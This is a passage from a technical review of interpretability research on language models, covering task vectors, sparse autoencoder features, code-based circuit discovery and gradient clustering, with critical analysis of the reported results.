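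Gibson and colleagues plotted the task vectors with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. With 64 chains, the vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and later separated into one cluster per chain. Similar clusters appeared in networks trained on up to 128 chains. Because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, a patching test on the 128-chain network is stronger evidence. The researchers stored φ at every position while the network read a sequence from chain A, then wrote those values into a run on a sequence from chain B. Suppose the current state in B's sequence is 3, which usually leads to 7 in chain A and to 1 in chain B. The patched network predicts 7 because it applies A's transitions to B's current state, which shows that the network uses information contained in the clusters.

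### When the number of training tasks grows

The network memorises the chains' tables when there are fewer than about 94 chains. With more, it first learns a general method, an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence and predicts whatever followed them. This method works even on chains the network has never seen. If there are not too many chains, further training replaces the general method with memorised tables, which is how the 128-chain network formed its clusters. Above about 256 chains, the network memorises only some of them. Two extrapolations suggest that it would memorise none beyond roughly 5,000 or 7,000 chains.

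The first threshold arises because whichever of two circuits predicts well first weakens the training signal for the other. When Gibson and colleagues made one part of the induction head learn ten times more slowly, the threshold about doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper limit seems to depend mainly on how many task vectors the second MLP block can turn into the right tables.

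Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a similar shift. Most of their networks had six layers, and the tasks included Markov chains and biased dice. They approximate an activation as a sum:

h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν_token

μ is the average activation at that position, θ_k is the task vector for task k, measured from the average, and ν_token is the effect of the current token. The weights β_k add up to 1. In networks trained on three tasks, these weights closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Suppose there are two equally likely dice, one that shows a six half the time and one that shows it a tenth of the time. After a single six, the probability of the first die is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, so β for that die should be about 0.83. The activation then lies between the two task vectors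 and moves toward one of them as evidence accumulates. A clustering algorithm applied to short prompts may therefore find a spread of points instead of groups.

Yan and colleagues then gave three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among varying numbers of rare ones. With more rare tasks, the network increasingly handled unfamiliar tasks in directions almost at right angles to the common task vectors. In the Markov-chain network, removing the task-vector directions eliminated all the benefit of context on the common tasks but only 13% of it on unfamiliar ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 2% of the benefit on the common tasks and 99.6% on unfamiliar ones. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test, which suggests that it depends on having little data for each rare task. That fits the race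 in the two-layer network, since memorising a chain takes longer when its sequences are rarer.

For some tasks, the activations hold no compact summary of the input that could form clusters. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a string of balanced brackets among random digits. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The exact sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network was evidently keeping the whole sequence.

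Language models are trained on far more varied data than any of these networks. Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, activations in the middle layers moved toward the vector for the right task as the number of examples grew. But they built the task vectors from labelled prompts and did not intervene on these models, so the result shows only that activations approach known task positions. It does not show that an algorithm would discover the tasks without labels.

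### Detecting a task and carrying it out

A task vector combines everything the model has inferred about the task at one position. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to break it into parts in Gemma-1 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. When they passed a task vector straight through an autoencoder, they got more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant. A task vector is an average over many activations, unlike the single activations on which the autoencoder was trained. They therefore adjusted the feature weights w to minimise:

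L = L_task(w) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

L_task is the model's error on prompts without examples when the vector rebuilt from those features steers the model. The method removed about 70% of the active features and preserved the vector's effect.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found two kinds of feature. Task-detection features respond when an example has just been completed, and 96.76% of their total activation on in-context prompts falls on output tokens. Task-execution features respond just before an answer is due, with 89.80% of their activation on arrows. In "hot → cold, big →", the antonym detector is active at "cold" and the antonym executor at the next arrow. When the researchers ablated the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the corresponding execution features became much less active. The effect was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning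 a verb into its "-ing" form.

Adding a single execution feature to the model usually improved only one task, but related translation tasks shared a feature, with the particular language apparently encoded elsewhere. The features are therefore sometimes less specific than the tasks people listed. Activations also depend on token position, so a clustering algorithm that pooled them from every token could put the detection and execution of one task in different clusters.

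The autoencoders learned their features without task labels, but Kharlapenko and colleagues needed labels to select the relevant features, because they started from the vector for a known task.

### Families of benchmark tasks

*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studies quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. It clusters 22 benchmark tasks by attention-head activity, using nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and 200 examples per task. For each task, Hu and Ramachandran recorded how far every head's activation departed from its average across all tasks. They compared these profiles by cosine similarity and grouped them with Ward linkage, which starts with every task in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups.

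To choose the number of groups, they used silhouette scores. For each task, the silhouette is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the task's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means the task fits its group well, a score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another group. Averaging over all tasks gives a score for the whole grouping. The calculation needs at least two groups, so it cannot show that a single group would be best.

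Hu and Ramachandran tried two to eight groups. The score peaked sharply at two, and every model made the same split between formal or structured tasks and the rest. There was a lower plateau around five groups, where scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 across the models. They report five because it was the finest division that stayed stable in all nine:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Formal or structured | Dyck languages (balanced brackets), LSAT logic puzzles, computer-science algorithms, operators, repeat-copy logic |
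| Short-context completion | COPA, OpenBookQA, LAMBADA, Winograd, Winogrande |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, BoolQ, and CoQA in seven models |
| Factual retrieval | Jeopardy, Wikidata questions |
| Multiple choice | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA |

A few tasks did not group consistently. CommonsenseQA, for example, grouped with seven different sets of tasks. The silhouette scores also depend on which components the profile includes. Adding MLP neurons lowered the score for Llama-3-8B from 0.54 to 0.43.

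The algorithm used no group names, but its input was one average profile per task, so the examples had already been sorted by task label. A task's 200 examples could be widely scattered and still produce a single average profile. The result is therefore evidence that tasks form families, but not that individual prompts separate by task.

### The confound of surface form

Hu and Ramachandran think the groups reflect what the tasks demand of a model. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge grouped together in all nine models, which they attribute to a single multiple-choice mechanism. But both benchmarks consist of school science questions in the same format, so they would probably group together on vocabulary and layout alone. The reading-comprehension tasks could group by length, since their prompts all include a passage. The LSAT puzzles are better evidence for Hu and Ramachandran's explanation, because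 they group with strings of brackets despite being written in ordinary English. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since all nine were tested on the same benchmarks. Hu and Ramachandran report no control for format, vocabulary or length.

The most direct control presents the same task in several formats and several tasks in the same format, then checks whether activations group by task or by format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each attention head, it measures how similar the head's outputs are for every pair of prompts. It then compares this table of similarities with a separate table for each attribute, such as concept, language or response type, which has a 1 where two prompts share the attribute and a 0 elsewhere. A head that encodes the concept of an antonym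 should give similar outputs for antonym prompts in English and French.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) applies this method to function vectors, which are task vectors made by summing the average outputs of the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than the others here, function vectors grouped by prompt format rather than by concept. Those from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors built instead from the heads that best tracked the concept did group by concept across formats, although those from the same format still had a similarity of 0.55. A vector can therefore make a model perform a task and still cluster by format, which weakens any argument that clusters must reflect the task because their vectors work when inserted elsewhere.

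Another control keeps the surface form of the input constant and changes only the rule. Gibson and colleagues came close to this by using the same states and layout for all their chains. The chains still differ in how often each state appears, but the patching test shows that the network uses the task vector to choose a transition table. Their plots from early in training also show that the barely trained network had no clear clusters when it read the same kinds of sequence, so surface differences were not enough to create them. Yan and colleagues go further in one respect by separating the effect of the current token from that of the task. For a similar purpose, the VQ-VAE experiment on GPT-2 small compared IOI prompts with near-copies containing a third name.

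Even when tasks have matched inputs, their answers can reveal which task is which. In pretrained language models given ten examples, *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found distinct clusters for the logical operations AND and OR, while XOR and XNOR overlapped with a comparison class. It also found that task vectors worked better for tasks whose activations separated clearly, and took this as a sign that the model had encoded those tasks well. But on random bits, AND gives a 1 a quarter of the time and OR three quarters, while XOR and XNOR both give it half the time. The operations that formed distinct clusters are the ones with unbalanced answers, so the clusters could partly reflect the proportion of 1s in the prompt. Choosing examples with equal numbers of 0 and 1 answers would test this.

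Format is a less likely explanation for a feature's activity if the feature responds to the same task in unrelated kinds of text. The antonym execution feature in Gemma is also active in ordinary prose, without arrows or lists of examples, on the "and" between two contrasting words. Kharlapenko and colleagues illustrate this with the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which do not show how reliably it responds.

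### One algorithm, many clusters

Even if surface form did not explain the clusters, different clusters could still use the same algorithm. The 128-chain network had a cluster for each chain, but it processed all the chains with the same circuit, which encodes pairs, averages them and looks up a table. The clusters reflected differences in what the circuit retrieved.

A network can also use more than one algorithm for the same task. At intermediate values of K, the network first predicted a chain with an induction head and later predicted the same chain with a memorised table. Gibson and colleagues distinguished the two methods by comparing the network's predictions on familiar and unfamiliar chains, measuring where its attention heads attended, and ablating the connections between its components one at a time.

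## Finding the attention heads that serve a task from their codes

To find the parts of a network that a task depends on, which a cluster of activations doesn't show, a researcher can give each layer or attention head its own code. The researcher then looks for components whose codes differ between positive prompts, on which the model performs the task, and negative prompts, on which it doesn't.

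### A decision tree over codes

*Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* (Charles O'Neill, 2024) compared 500 IOI prompts with 500 random passages from the internet. A VQ-VAE gave each prompt 13 codes, one per layer of GPT-2 small. O'Neill then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, to tell the two sets apart by their codes. With at most two tests per prompt, the tree classified 93% of held-out prompts correctly.

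The tree relied on the final layer, where one code covered over 40% of the IOI prompts. When O'Neill decoded that code into token predictions, the ten most likely tokens were all names. The code meant roughly "a name comes next". Few internet passages break off just before a name, so the tree could separate the IOI prompts from internet text without any information about how the model chooses between two names.

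O'Neill then made the negatives much closer to the positives by having a third person do the giving. The earlier example would become "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". A name still comes next, but no name is repeated. O'Neill also cut the codebook to 32 entries and coded the output of each attention layer and MLP block separately, instead of the running total in the residual stream. A tree five questions deep now reached 89%, and the most informative code came from attention layer 8. That layer holds two of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name that only the positives have. When O'Neill patched activations on eight IOI prompts, patching attention layer 8 also raised the logit difference more than patching any other attention layer.

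The VQ-VAE may not have been necessary for this. A plot of the raw outputs of attention layer 8 along their two main directions of variation also separated the two sets.

To get a whole circuit, O'Neill trained more trees to predict the most informative code from the codes of earlier layers, and repeated this back toward the input. The result was a chain of six attention layers, each with at least one head from the hand-found IOI circuit. O'Neill put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.02%, while warning that the estimate was heavily simplified. It treats the chain as six layers drawn from 24, of which eight count as correct:

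C(8, 6) / C(24, 6) = 28 / 134,596 = 0.02%

Half of those 24 layers are MLP blocks, which contain no heads. If only the 12 attention layers are eligible, the probability is 28 / 924, or 3%. Eight is also too low a count. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are spread over every attention layer except layer 1, so 11 of the 12 are correct:

C(11, 6) / C(12, 6) = 462 / 924 = 50%

Six attention layers picked at random would do as well half the time. The procedure avoided MLP blocks, which would happen by chance only 0.7% of the time, but this is little evidence of which heads matter. The codes also describe only the last token, while the duplicate-token and previous-token heads act at earlier words in the IOI task, so their layers probably appear in the chain by coincidence. The match with the S-inhibition heads is better evidence because those heads act at the last token.

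### Counting the codes that only the task produces

O'Neill and Bui assigned codes to individual heads instead of layers. For each task, they prepared 250 positive and 250 negative prompts and averaged every head's output over all token positions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on ten of the prompts, then used it to encode all 500, taking the strongest feature as the head's code. In GPT-2 small, each prompt gives 144 codes, one per head.

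Let P be the set of codes that a head produces on positive prompts, and N the set it produces on negative ones. The head's score is:

u = |P − N| / |P ∪ N|

The numerator counts the codes that appear only on positive prompts, and the denominator counts all the codes the head produced. If P = {3, 7, 9} and N = {3, 5}, then codes 7 and 9 appear only on positive prompts, the head produced four codes in total, and u = 2/4 = 0.5. A softmax then turns the scores of all the heads into positive numbers that add up to 1:

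s_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Every head with s_i above a threshold θ joins the predicted circuit. The softmax doesn't change the ranking of the heads.

Dividing by |P ∪ N| is optional. It slightly lowered the results on two of the three tasks, and the best thresholds only make sense without it. For IOI, the best θ was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With the division, u is a ratio between 0 and 1, so each of the 144 heads has an s_i of at least about 0.0026 and all of them would pass that threshold. Without it, u is a raw count, and a head passes if it has up to about 35 fewer positive-only codes than the top head.

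A raw count favours heads whose outputs vary. A head that produces code 7 on every positive prompt and code 5 on every negative one separates the two sets perfectly, but its count is only 1. The head in the earlier example has a count of 2, even though its code 3 appears in both sets. A code that appears on one positive prompt also counts as much as one that appears on all 250. O'Neill and Bui suggest that the autoencoder assigns more codes to active heads, and that active heads are more likely to belong to the circuit. This is plausible for a head whose output depends on the particular names or numbers in the prompt, but less so for one that does the same thing every time.

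A second version of the method, which they call edge-level, looks at pairs of heads. For heads g and h, let C⁺(a, b) be the number of positive prompts on which g has code a while h has code b, and let C⁻(a, b) be the same count for negative prompts. The score of the pair is:

U(g, h) = Σ C⁺(a, b), summed over code pairs with C⁻(a, b) = 0

Suppose head g has code 3 and head h has code 8 on the same four positive prompts. Both codes also occur on negative prompts, but never on the same one. The first version ignores both codes because each appears in N. The second adds 4 to the pair's score. O'Neill and Bui rank all pairs, keep the top half in most of their analyses, and give each head a point for each of those pairs it belongs to. The softmax and threshold work as before. Despite its name, this version also returns a list of heads, and it doesn't check whether the output of one head in a pair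 reaches the other.

### Results on three tasks

O'Neill and Bui tested the method on IOI and two other tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with any two digits above 17. If Y is the starting year's last two digits and p_y is the probability of completion y, the model's score is the probability difference:

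PD = Σ_(y>Y) p_y − Σ_(y≤Y) p_y

In the negative prompts, the second year starts with an earlier century, as in "from 1517 to 14", so no completion is right.

The docstring task uses a much smaller transformer with four layers and no MLP blocks. The prompt is a Python function with arguments such as page, names and size, followed by documentation that describes the arguments in order. After the entries for page and names, the model should predict "size". The negative prompts put random names in the documentation, so its order no longer indicates which argument comes next.

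O'Neill and Bui compared their method with ACDC and two older methods. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much the result depends on each head. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without hurting performance. They scored each method by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the hand-found circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing, the table shows the better result from two ablation methods. For codes, it shows the average and standard deviation, with the same autoencoder settings on every task.

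| Task | Version | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | heads | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 ± 0.016 |
| Greater-than | heads | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 ± 0.058 |
| Docstring | heads | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 ± 0.014 |
| IOI | edges | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.840 ± 0.016 |
| Greater-than | edges | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.856 ± 0.021 |
| Docstring | edges | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.914 ± 0.020 |

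Codes have the highest score in four of the six rows, but only their leads on IOI heads and greater-than edges are clearly larger than the variation between runs. On docstring, codes do worse than both ACDC and subnetwork probing. O'Neill and Bui also report docstring scores of 0.945 and 0.974, which would put codes slightly ahead, but they got these by tuning the autoencoder for the highest AUC on that task. This tuning used the known circuit, which a researcher with a new task wouldn't have.

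The method usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC can take hours. It also finds both negative name mover heads, which ACDC tends to miss, because a code doesn't depend on whether a head helps or hurts the right answer.

O'Neill and Bui also tried a baseline without an autoencoder, which ranks heads by the size of the difference between their average outputs on positive and negative prompts. With about 500 prompts, its AUC was roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the results for codes. With only ten prompts it did worse than codes, and on docstring it got worse as the number of prompts grew. So codes seem more reliable than plain averages, and on IOI they need far fewer prompts, although the averages already contain most of the signal on two of the three tasks.

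Training the autoencoder on more prompts made the results worse on IOI and greater-than. O'Neill and Bui rightly present the small training set as a saving, but they don't explain the odd result that more data makes the autoencoder worse at finding the circuit. The method's success may not depend on how accurately the codes describe the heads' outputs.

### Forty heads against 26

O'Neill and Bui tested whether the selected heads are enough to perform the task by keeping them intact and replacing the outputs of all other heads with outputs from corrupted prompts. The corrupted prompts had a different name as the subject for IOI and a starting year ending in 01 for greater-than. The faithfulness values for greater-than are derived from the probability differences.

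| Heads left intact | IOI: number | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Greater-than: number | Probability difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 | 1.00 | 144 | 76.96% | 1.00 |
| Chosen by codes | 40 | 3.62 | 1.01 | 29 | 76.54% | 1.00 |
| Hand-found circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 1.08 | 9 | 71.30% | 0.95 |
| Random, from the rest | 40 | −2.23 | 0.19 | 29 | −37.91% | 0.02 |
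| None | 0 | −3.55 | 0.00 | 0 | −40.32% | 0.00 |

O'Neill and Bui write that their IOI circuit does better than the full model but worse than the hand-found circuit. But if the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior, the 40 heads do best because they come closest to the model's 3.55, while the hand-found circuit overshoots it.

The comparison favors the codes in three ways. First, the code-based circuits are larger than the hand-found ones, and larger circuits usually match the model more easily. At least 14 of the 40 IOI heads and 20 of the 29 greater-than heads are not in the hand-found circuits. Second, O'Neill and Bui set the threshold to the value that best matched the hand-found circuit, which again relies on already knowing the answer. Third, they drew the random heads only from those outside the code-based circuits. Drawing from all 144 heads would be a harder control because it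 would sometimes include important ones.

The test also doesn't show that each of the 40 heads is needed. Some may be included only because their outputs differ between the two sets of prompts. Several of the additional greater-than heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the original researchers had attributed the work to MLP blocks. O'Neill and Bui leave open whether these heads help with the task.

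They also applied the method to induction, the copying of a repeated sequence, in a two-layer transformer. The circuit's predictions came close to the full model's only when it included 12 to 15 of the model's 16 heads.

### What the negative prompts decide

O'Neill and Bui's method needs no performance measure to choose the heads, which they consider a fundamental advantage. But the two sets of prompts serve much the same purpose as a performance measure, because they determine which difference the method looks for. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that someone has to design these prompts carefully and that the method can't discover circuits without them.

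Different negative prompts give different circuits, just as different ablation methods do. On greater-than, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds of negative prompt, and the impossible century worked best. A starting year ending in 01 worked less well, probably because the model still uses the same heads to find a later year. Sentences unrelated to the task performed considerably worse. On IOI, adding random internet text to the autoencoder's training data lowered the AUC. O'Neill and Bui had expected it to help reveal heads that behave alike on positive and negative prompts, such as heads that detect names.

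The method has trouble finding heads that behave the same way in both sets of prompts, because it looks only for differences between the sets. In IOI, a previous-token head at "went" copies information about the name just before it, and it can do the same when Charlie is the one giving. O'Neill and Bui write that they would expect these heads to behave identically in both sets. Yet their circuit includes previous-token head 2.2, and they count its inclusion as a success. If this head does behave the same way in both sets, some other difference between the prompts must have produced the codes that appear only in the positive set.

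Such differences are hard to avoid. For example, "from 1517 to 15" repeats the century but "from 1517 to 14" doesn't, so a head that detects repeated tokens could produce different codes on the two sets without comparing any years. In a separate analysis, O'Neill and Bui trained an autoencoder on greater-than prompts alone. Its features separated the centuries almost perfectly but the years within a century only weakly, even though the right answer depends on the year. An autoencoder learns to reproduce whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what the task depends on.

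The method scored an AUC of 1.0 on four transformers compiled from known programs, but the negative examples made this result easy to get. A compiled transformer performs only one task, so no prompt can switch its circuit off. O'Neill and Bui instead created the negatives by setting the circuit's vectors to zero and adding noise to the others, so the method only had to detect a difference they had introduced themselves.

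Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a way to find heads from a single prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers used an 18-layer model with a sparse autoencoder at layer 9. They gave each feature active at "Jordan" an attribution score:

attr_i = a_i d_i · ∇L

a_i is the feature's activity, d_i is its dictionary vector, and ∇L is the gradient of the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "golf". The top feature responded to basketball words such as "layup". They then searched for heads that would turn this feature into a higher logit for "basketball" than for "golf". The same heads produced baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature. The method needs no set of negative prompts, but it still needs a contrast, which here comes from "golf". Without it, the scores could favour features that promote sports in general.

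### Different codes without an effect on the answer

An AUC measured against a hand-found circuit is only as reliable as that circuit. For instance, the original docstring circuit includes heads 0.2 and 0.4, but Conmy and colleagues later concluded that these heads don't matter for the task. O'Neill and Bui's method leaves both out, which would count as two mistakes in a comparison with the original circuit.

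A more basic problem is that a head's output can differ between two sets of prompts without affecting the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* ranked attention heads by their causal effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently their outputs tracked a concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings hardly overlapped. Patching activations between formats still identified the first group and not the second. Counting codes is closer to the second ranking, because it measures what a head's output distinguishes rather than how the output affects the answer. The two measures aren't the same, though, so the heads selected by their codes may overlap more with the causal heads than this result suggests. Ablating the selected heads one at a time would show which of them affect the answer on a given task.

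Even when a task depends on a head and the head's output contains task information, the head may not work the way its codes suggest. Philip Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating a set of five heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and a simple classifier could read task information from the heads' outputs. Moving the output of the most important head from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21, but the increase was 1.34 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was evidently passing on something broader about the prompt than which operation to perform. A researcher who found one code on additions and another on subtractions could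 easily have mislabelled them "add" and "subtract".

### Choosing heads to steer

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use codes to choose which attention heads to steer. They select the heads whose codes best separate truthful answers from untruthful ones, then add steering vectors to those heads' outputs to make the model's answers more truthful.

They train a separate vector-quantised autoencoder for each head on its output at the last token. The encoder's vector has eight segments, and each segment gets one of 32 codes, so a head's output becomes a sequence of eight codes. Alongside the usual VQ-VAE losses, a contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of answers with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Two small recurrent networks then learn to predict the code sequences, one from truthful answers and the other from untruthful ones. For a new answer with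 code sequence κ, the score is:

r = log p⁺(κ) − log p⁻(κ)

p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the sequence. The AUC of r on held-out answers becomes the head's rating. Unlike a count of unique codes, this rating takes account of how often codes occur and which codes follow one another. The labels also play a larger part here, because they shape the codes themselves. O'Neill and Bui had tried a contrastive loss too, but it made their circuits worse. Zhan and colleagues got their best results with a very small weight on theirs, 0.001.

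The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), chooses heads with linear classifiers. Both methods steered 48 heads.

| Model | No steering | Heads from linear classifiers | Heads from codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
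| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

Zhan and colleagues report improvements over ITI of up to 81.5%, but that figure comes from the Qwen model, where ITI made the answers much worse. Compared with no steering, steering with the codes gained 4.2 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 10%. The gain is consistent across the models and seems to come from the choice of heads. They also steer higher-rated heads more strongly, but on Llama2-7B-Chat, steering all 48 chosen heads equally gave almost the same accuracy (36.9%).

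In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads chosen by codes had little overlap with the 48 chosen by linear classifiers. That fits Zhan and colleagues' view that a linear classifier misses behaviour encoded in more complicated ways. However, choosing heads by codes takes much longer than O'Neill and Bui's method. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or about 14 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama2-7B-Chat unless many are trained in parallel.

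A successful steering experiment shows that intervening on these heads changes the model's answers. The model may still not normally use them to determine what is true, since the intervention might work through a head that usually contributes nothing.

### Later comparisons

No one seems to have independently replicated O'Neill and Bui's results. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a different method on the same three tasks but left codes out of the comparison because codes require training. The method splits each head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then traces how much the deviation contributes to later heads and to the answer. Its average AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for codes in O'Neill and Bui's table, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

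Hsu and colleagues criticise the code method for depending on carefully designed examples and for averaging over token positions. Their method can pick out a head at one position, such as an S-inhibition head at the final "to", and their best IOI circuit used only 0.4% of all head-position pairs. Their method also recovers negative and backup name movers well, so finding the negative ones is no longer an advantage unique to codes.

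Researchers still test newer methods against the circuits found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) recovers the IOI circuit better than ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC does better on greater-than. In *S^3martCirc* (2026), only activation patching recovers about as much of the IOI circuit as the new method does. Several other methods find much less of it, even when they can select 200 components. High overlap with a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee good results on other tests, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports overlap, recovered behaviour and the effects of ablation separately.

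Established methods can also be unstable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC's circuits vary substantially with the order in which it tests a layer's heads, and that EAP's circuits for IOI depend on the names in the prompts. The code method's AUC on IOI varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.016, but the runs may still have selected different heads.

All of these methods combine many prompts into one list of components, which can hide differences within a task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced individual sparse autoencoder features through GPT-2 small, without reducing them to codes. It compared an IOI prompt beginning "When Mary and John" with one beginning "When John and Mary". Both circuits largely agreed with the one found by hand, but they differed subtly from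 each other. A count of codes over all 250 positive prompts would mix the two orders.

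## Grouping inputs by the computation they trigger

A researcher can avoid mixing two mechanisms in one circuit by sorting the prompts first and then looking for a circuit in each group. The sorting has to reflect what the network does with each prompt, because prompts that look alike may trigger different computations. A network might also use the same counting mechanism to continue "7, 8, 9," and "Chapter 1 ... Chapter 2 ... Chapter", even though they share hardly any text.

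Gradients offer one way to detect which inputs trigger the same computation. The gradient of a prompt's loss has one number per parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Parameters that play no part in the prediction have gradients near zero. Suppose a network has three parameters, two in a counting module and one in a module that copies names. Two counting prompts might have gradients of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and a name-copying prompt might have a gradient of (0, 0, 3). The counting prompts' gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with the name-copying prompt's gradient. Attribution scores can be compared in the same way, with one number per edge instead of one per parameter.

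### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a clustering method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. To explain why language models improve smoothly as they grow, they conjectured that models learn discrete skills, or "quanta", starting with the most frequently used. They used QDG to look for these skills in the smallest of the Pythia family of open language models, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

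They began with 10,000 tokens of ordinary text that the model predicted with a probability above 90%, since a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. They left out tokens that the model could copy from an earlier repetition in the same text, because these are very common and QDG had trouble grouping them. For each remaining token, they computed the gradient of the loss for the weights in the attention and MLP layers and scaled it to a length of 1, which gives ĝ. They then compared every pair of tokens:

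C_ij = ĝ_i · ĝ_j

Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij) / π

C is the cosine similarity of two gradients, and Ĉ converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Ĉ is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0.67 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as nodes in a network where Ĉ gives the strength of each link. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each token new coordinates that place strongly linked tokens close together, then runs k-means on those coordinates. Michaud and colleagues used 400 clusters for the examples they published.

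In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, QDG found a cluster for predicting "time" after "Once upon a", one for the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", and one for nouns that the story had already mentioned. In the Pythia model, one cluster contained numbered sequences in which the tokens to predict were various numbers, but most clusters involved predicting a single token. Michaud and colleagues read the clusters and concluded that the examples in each usually also shared a reason for the prediction. However, the gradient depends on the token to be predicted, so some grouping by output is likely even without a shared mechanism.

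They also tried QDG on a small network trained on 500 known subtasks, each requiring the parity of a different set of three bits. On average, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks. But cluster sizes fell more slowly with rank than subtask frequencies did, at about rank^−1.1 compared with rank^−1.4.

QDG puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that a single skill produces each prediction. Michaud and colleagues called this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which their theory would explain by several skills contributing to the same prediction. The similarity measure can also give a low score to two predictions that use the same module. If changing the module's weights would help one prediction and hurt the other, their gradients can point in opposite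 directions and get a similarity near 0.

### Methods that followed

QDG is now mainly of historical interest. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) extended it to 100,000 tokens on Pythia-70M, which is the same model with its embeddings included in the parameter count. There were about 5 billion pairs to compare, so the researchers instead compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and ran k-means on the results. They also clustered 8,192 tokens by activations and by attribution scores. They then found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for each cluster, producing thousands of circuits.

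Circuits showed that the model used more than one mechanism in each of two clusters that had looked like single skills. In one cluster, the next word was always "to". The model used one mechanism after words such as "excited", as in "They were excited to", and another after an object, as in "They asked us to". The other cluster contained numbered sequences, which the model continued using both general counting features and narrow features that recognise a particular repeated pattern. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) grouped the features of such circuits automatically and also found a group for repeated context in the numbered sequences.

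Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, dropped the assumption of one skill per input. They approximate each gradient g as a combination of a few learned directions:

g ≈ V_out Λ V_in g

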